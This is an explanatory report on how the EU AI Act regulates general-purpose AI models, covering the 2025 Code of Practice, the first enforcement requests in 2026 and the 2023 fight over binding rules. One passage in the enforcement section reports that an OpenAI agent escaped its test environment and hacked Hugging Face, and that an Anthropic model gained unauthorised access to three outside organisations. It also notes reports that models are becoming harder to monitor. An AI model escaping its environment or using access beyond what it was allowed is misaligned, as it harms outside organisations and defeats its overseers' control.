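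The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the chapter on safety and security is only for those in the upper tier. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed that summer, as did Aleph Alpha, which had joined the industry statement against the compute test in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

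Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission's guidelines suggest that companies that don't sign compare their own measures with the Code and explain the gaps. They can also expect more requests for information, since the Office knows less about how they comply. The Commission may take signatories' commitments into account when it sets a fine.

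Drafting the Code reopened the question of what counts as a systemic risk. The third draft, from March 2025, required providers to assess a short list of risks and moved others, including large-scale illegal discrimination, to an optional list. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that this narrowed a law already in force, because the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers fundamental rights and society as a whole.

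The final Code requires signatories to assess four risks in every case:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must identify other risks, including those to fundamental rights, and decide whether each is systemic for their model. Calling this process "optional" is therefore an overstatement. But the result depends largely on the provider's own judgement, and the critics had wanted the assessment of these risks to be compulsory.

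The Code is stricter than the Act on outside testing. Signatories commit to independent external evaluations of upper-tier models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. This restores much of the October proposal for outside testing, but without the public register of vetted testers and only for companies that sign.

### The rules in operation

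The duties for models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision in the first year as very cooperative (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

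The 2026 amendment of the Act did not change this timetable. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk systems in regulated products to August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The rules for models therefore became enforceable 16 months before the first of these high-risk rules.

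The amendment dealt more with products built on the models. The Act already allowed the AI Office to supervise a system when the same company had developed both the system and its model. In its proposal for the amendment, the Commission sought to make this power exclusive and extend it to AI systems in very large platforms and search engines. It has also drafted procedures for such cases, which the Future of Life Institute addresses in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*. Like the October plan, the proposal included central supervision of widely used products, but it did not bring back that plan's additional testing and risk duties.

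On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the powers to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. It also opened channels for public complaints, complaints from downstream developers and whistleblower reports. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The first requests for information went out on 24 August. Mätzler reports that upper-tier providers received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports more than 30 recipients and describes two strands, one on the safety of the most advanced models and one on copyright and transparency.

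Two incidents that summer made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Parliament's negotiator Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face case from a company blog post. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the AI Office had questioned both companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the companies had volunteered documents but the Office had found them insufficient.

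Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) both report a dispute over whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the developer of an unreleased model that escapes from a test can argue that no duty yet applied. That argument is much weaker if the company's model was already on the market at the time of the incident. The Commission can counter that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, which the November 2023 text did not, as well as risks from placing it on the market, putting it into service or using it. It remains open whether that duty can begin before release.

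In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. The enforcement steps reported by early December were all requests for information, with no fines or orders to withdraw a model.

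Three civil-society organisations, two members of Parliament and several researchers have urged EU leaders to move from evaluations to fines and removal from the market if necessary. In their open letter, which Uuk also summarises, they object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They call on the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including training compute figures and evaluation results.

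## Why France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules, and how a deal was reached

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to keep legally binding duties for models out of the AI Act, which put the whole law at risk for several weeks. The duties in the final law are binding, so the Commission could demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

### The breakdown of 9 and 10 November

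The governments raised their objections at a Council working party meeting on 9 November. According to Mangin's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, they wanted to base the law's requirements on the risk posed by AI systems rather than by foundation models. Early reports, including one by IAPP, named only France and Germany, while later accounts add Italy.

The next day, Parliament's representatives jointly walked out of a technical meeting with the Council because the presidency no longer had a clear negotiating mandate, the German news service Table.Media reported. Parliament had already made a concession by accepting tiers, which meant much lighter rules for most models than its June position contained. Its negotiators were now defending that compromise against governments that wanted no binding tiers at all.

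Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP that on the day of the walkout he would have put the law's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%". Five days later his estimate was back to even odds. Parliament's negotiator Dragoș Tudorache regarded the trilogue of 6 December as the last date for a deal because European elections were due in 2024. On 15 November his colleague Brando Benifei suggested that a deal could be reached by leaving the rules for models to a future AI body and to implementing acts, but he called this undesirable, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

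### What the three governments proposed

Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in a joint non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, which became public on 18 November. They thanked the presidency for its efforts but rejected the core of its plan. They wrote that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". They accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems, but opposed "un-tested norms" for the underlying models and any division of those models into two tiers.

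The three governments instead wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The codes could follow Article 69 of the draft Act, which dealt with voluntary codes, and principles that the G7 countries had agreed in their Hiroshima process. The mandatory element was a model card, a document describing how a model works, what it can do and what its limits are. The governments listed examples of its contents: the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security.

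An AI governance body could draw up guidelines and check the cards. Companies could easily report breaches of the code, and the authority would publish any suspected violation. There would be no sanctions at first. A sanction system could follow only after an observation period of unspecified length, if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and failed to correct the breaches. It would also require a prior analysis and impact assessment.

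It was unclear whom the commitments would bind. A Reuters report, published by Euronews as *EU AI Act*, described them as voluntary but binding on companies that signed up. It also said the governments wanted the rules of conduct and transparency to bind everyone. These descriptions are consistent only if every developer had to publish a model card but could choose whether to accept the rest of the code.

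In *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Jascha Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions. Under the three countries' proposal, the governance body could check the model cards, so he overstated the case when he wrote that there would be no external check. A developer might also lose customers if suspected violations were published. But the proposal gave the governance body no means of making a developer change its model. Any sanctions introduced later would have concerned only transparency, so a developer could have complied by accurately describing a dangerous flaw in its model card without fixing it.

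### The lobbying behind the positions

Large companies had lobbied on foundation models long before November. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outside interests in 2023: 84 with companies or trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The group also obtained position papers that companies had sent to the Swedish government and other member states. Meta sent a 134-page table with its own wording beside the three institutions' texts.

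The American companies wanted different things. Google first proposed rules only for the most capable models in high-risk uses, and in October called on negotiators to reject the upper tier. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts from the duties, but in a paper of 13 October it supported rules for the most capable models alone. Corporate Europe Observatory sees the paper's date, four days before the presidency's note, as proof of inside knowledge. Microsoft may well have known of the plan before the public did, but the presidency had just spent more than a week consulting the other governments, so the information could have come from many sources.

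Two European start-ups had closer ties to the governments that changed the course of the talks. In Germany, Aleph Alpha listed the AI Act among its lobbying subjects in the Bundestag lobby register (2023). Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that the company had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended the cabinet's August retreat. Lobbying papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl show that Aleph Alpha wanted the law to regulate applications, not models. This became the German government's position.

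In France, Cédric O was the link between the government and Mistral AI. He had been minister for digital affairs until May 2022. He became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024, as the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (2026) records. Mistral met the head of the Commission's digital department within about two months of the company's founding, and President Macron invited it to dinner at the Élysée Palace. O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, both sat on the French government's committee on generative AI, as did representatives of Google and Meta.

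Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two start-ups "tipped the scales". The meetings are well documented, but their effect on government policy is an inference. The founder of another French start-up, Dust, boasted after the Élysée dinner that the state had made an announcement based on something he had said a week earlier, though the quoted remark does not identify the announcement. The Commission had already built its 2021 draft on the argument for regulating uses of AI, and Microsoft had put the same argument to the Commission in March 2023. France and Germany also had their own reason to listen, because both hoped to build a national AI industry.

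O has been accused of changing his views when he changed jobs. As a minister in 2022, he said that Europe needed more regulation, even if that made its rules differ from US rules. Under oath in May 2026, he told a French parliamentary inquiry that his positions had not changed at all. He said he still supported strict rules for risky uses, such as AI products for children, and objected only to regulating the technology itself. He also said the provisions he opposed dated from September 2023, although Parliament had voted for duties on all foundation models in June 2023.

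Trade associations openly supported the governments. The French and German business federations, Medef and BDI, backed the non-paper, according to the campaign site Don't Spy EU. CCIA Europe, whose members include large technology companies, led 15 associations in calling for rules on high-risk applications only. Digital industry associations welcomed the governments' move to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023) of 23 November. They warned that a company with 50 employees could have to spend well over €300,000 on compliance. But this figure was for putting a single AI-enabled product on the market, and the non-paper would have left the rules for products in place. It is therefore little guide to the cost of the rules for models.

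The lobbying drew new criticism in February 2024, when Microsoft and Mistral announced a partnership. Microsoft would invest €15 million in Mistral, which would train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers. Mistral had presented itself as a European alternative to the American companies, and Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether it had acted as a front for Microsoft. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that the companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied for looser rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the talks had taken "some months of work".

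Mistral was negotiating with Microsoft, an American company, while it lobbied, so officials heard its case for European independence without knowing about the talks. This does not show that Microsoft directed the lobbying. In its October paper, Microsoft accepted rules for the most capable models, which suggests that the two companies' positions differed.

### Would the rules have harmed European companies?

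The three governments wanted European companies to "emerge and carry our voice and values in the global race of AI". O wrote that the planned rules would in practice prohibit European large language models. This criticism had some merit against Parliament's June text, which had no tiers, but much less against the tiered plan. Gulf News, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that the plan was partly meant to spare start-ups. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten providers would fall into the upper tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

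A start-up that caught up with those companies would eventually enter the tier too. O made this point in 2026, arguing that powerful models would become easier to train and that a small company could cross the compute threshold without many users. He would have preferred strong duties for providers with many users or risky applications. He also told the inquiry that companies above the threshold must seek authorisation, but the Act only requires them to notify the Commission.

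According to the Reuters report in Euronews, the governments also feared that customers would trust smaller European providers less if only the large American ones had to follow the rules. This concern supports equal treatment, but not weak rules. It also fits poorly with the claim that stricter duties would put European developers at a disadvantage.

In early 2024 Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis said it was fine. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch* (2026), Mensch testified that Mistral had five compliance staff, who also dealt with data protection and copyright law. They made up about 0.5% of the company's roughly 1,000 employees. Mensch considered the cost bearable for Mistral but thought the rules frightened new founders and favoured large companies, which can absorb such costs more easily. He gave no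 figures on founders who had left Europe because of the Act.

Most of Mistral's European rivals have since fallen behind. Fortune's *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* (January 2025) reported that well-funded start-ups in Germany and the UK had faltered or stopped making major models. *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Aleph Alpha had moved from frontier models to business products, including adapted versions of other companies' models. These changes began before the duties for models took effect in August 2025, so compliance costs are unlikely to be the main cause. O himself told the inquiry that Europe's first problem was a lack of private capital.

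### Does the risk lie in the model or its use?

Second, the governments argued that the risks of AI arise from its applications. O compared a model to a hammer in his testimony to the inquiry, saying that the law does not regulate hammers but forbids people to hit each other with them. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that a hammer does not decide where it strikes. O's comparison works for a harm that depends entirely on the user's intention, but less well for a defect that the developer built into the model, because every product based on the model may inherit it.

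In his reply in Verfassungsblog, Bareis argued mainly that security gaps or discriminatory biases in one model could spread to many applications, and that the non-paper would pass the cost of compliance from the biggest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms and public bodies. These firms and bodies would have learned about known defects from the model cards, but the developer would not have had to fix them.

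*Protect the EU AI Act*, by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, also disputed the claim that the law never regulates products at the model level. It pointed out that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models, which makes the model a product in its own right.

Other critics were more worried that the law would fail. Researchers, think tanks and civil-society organisations endorsed the Spanish approach in an open letter, arguing that duties for developers would protect smaller European businesses as well as citizens. AI experts told the German government in a letter on 28 November that a weakened or failed Act would be "a historic failure".

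Amnesty International's *EU* (2023) called the choice between innovation and regulation "a false dichotomy". Amnesty's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, urged the three governments to stop delaying the talks. Her examples of harm were uses of AI in mass surveillance, policing and welfare decisions. The non-paper would have kept rules on such uses, so Amnesty's strongest point was the danger of losing the whole Act.

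### From the Commission's compromise to the vote

The Commission circulated its compromise on 19 November, the day after the non-paper became public. It kept the tiers but applied them to "general-purpose AI models", and introduced codes of practice for models with systemic risks. Taylor Wessing judged that the text weakened the rules overall and noted that it became the basis for further talks. The compromise gave the three governments codes and lighter duties but kept duties in the law for Parliament.

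Parliament and the Council presidency still disagreed on 27 November. Parliament's negotiators would accept a code if the law also contained basic duties for all models and binding rules on testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact for those with systemic risks. The presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes, according to Agence Europe.

The presidency's note to the ambassadors the next day, *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the EU, 2023), was more flexible. The presidency adopted the Commission's two-tier structure with codes of practice. It assured the governments that the text contained "only very limited obligations", which providers could meet by following a code. Those obligations were still part of the law, so both sides could see the wording as a success.

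The dispute over foundation models had nearly ended the talks in November. The final trilogue began on 6 December, and after a first session of 22 hours the negotiators had a provisional agreement on the issue, as Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported. The agreement was close to the Commission's text, and the codes would complement the rules instead of replacing them. Parliament also obtained duties on model evaluation and on reporting energy consumption. The negotiators then spent another day on prohibited practices and police use of biometric identification.

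France continued to press for changes. When the Belgian presidency presented the final text in January 2024, France and Germany wanted to reopen the question of general-purpose AI, according to Mangin's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions*. France was also concerned about how much the copyright rules would make public, and some governments wanted to reduce the AI Office's mandate. But at least four governments would have had to vote against the text to block it. On 2 February 2024, the ambassadors approved it unanimously.

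### The non-paper's demands in the final law

The three governments lost on the main principle but obtained several of their practical demands.

| Demand | Result | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate applications, not the technology | Rejected | Providers of models have duties whatever the final use |
| Distinguish models from general-purpose AI systems | Accepted | Separate definitions and rules |
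| No two-tier approach | Rejected | Additional duties for models with systemic risk |
| Codes of conduct in place of legal duties | Mostly rejected | Codes help providers show compliance, but the duties also bind those that do not sign |
| Mandatory model cards | Accepted in substance | Technical documentation and information for downstream developers, with an exemption for some open-source models |
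| A body to draw up guidelines and check compliance | Accepted and strengthened | The AI Office, which can demand information and evaluate models |
| A way for companies to report breaches | Accepted in part | Downstream developers can complain to the AI Office |
| No sanctions at first | Accepted only as a delay | Fines became possible a year after the duties took effect |
| A role for European standards | Accepted | Compliance with a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity |

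The non-paper was more demanding than the Act on one point. The governments suggested that the model card for every foundation model should cover red-teaming, whereas the Act requires a description of such tests only for models in the upper tier.

The Act is further from the three governments' position on sanctions than the one-year delay suggests. The governments wanted a system of penalties to be designed only after repeated, uncorrected breaches. The Act already contains one, and the Commission can fine a provider for a first breach.
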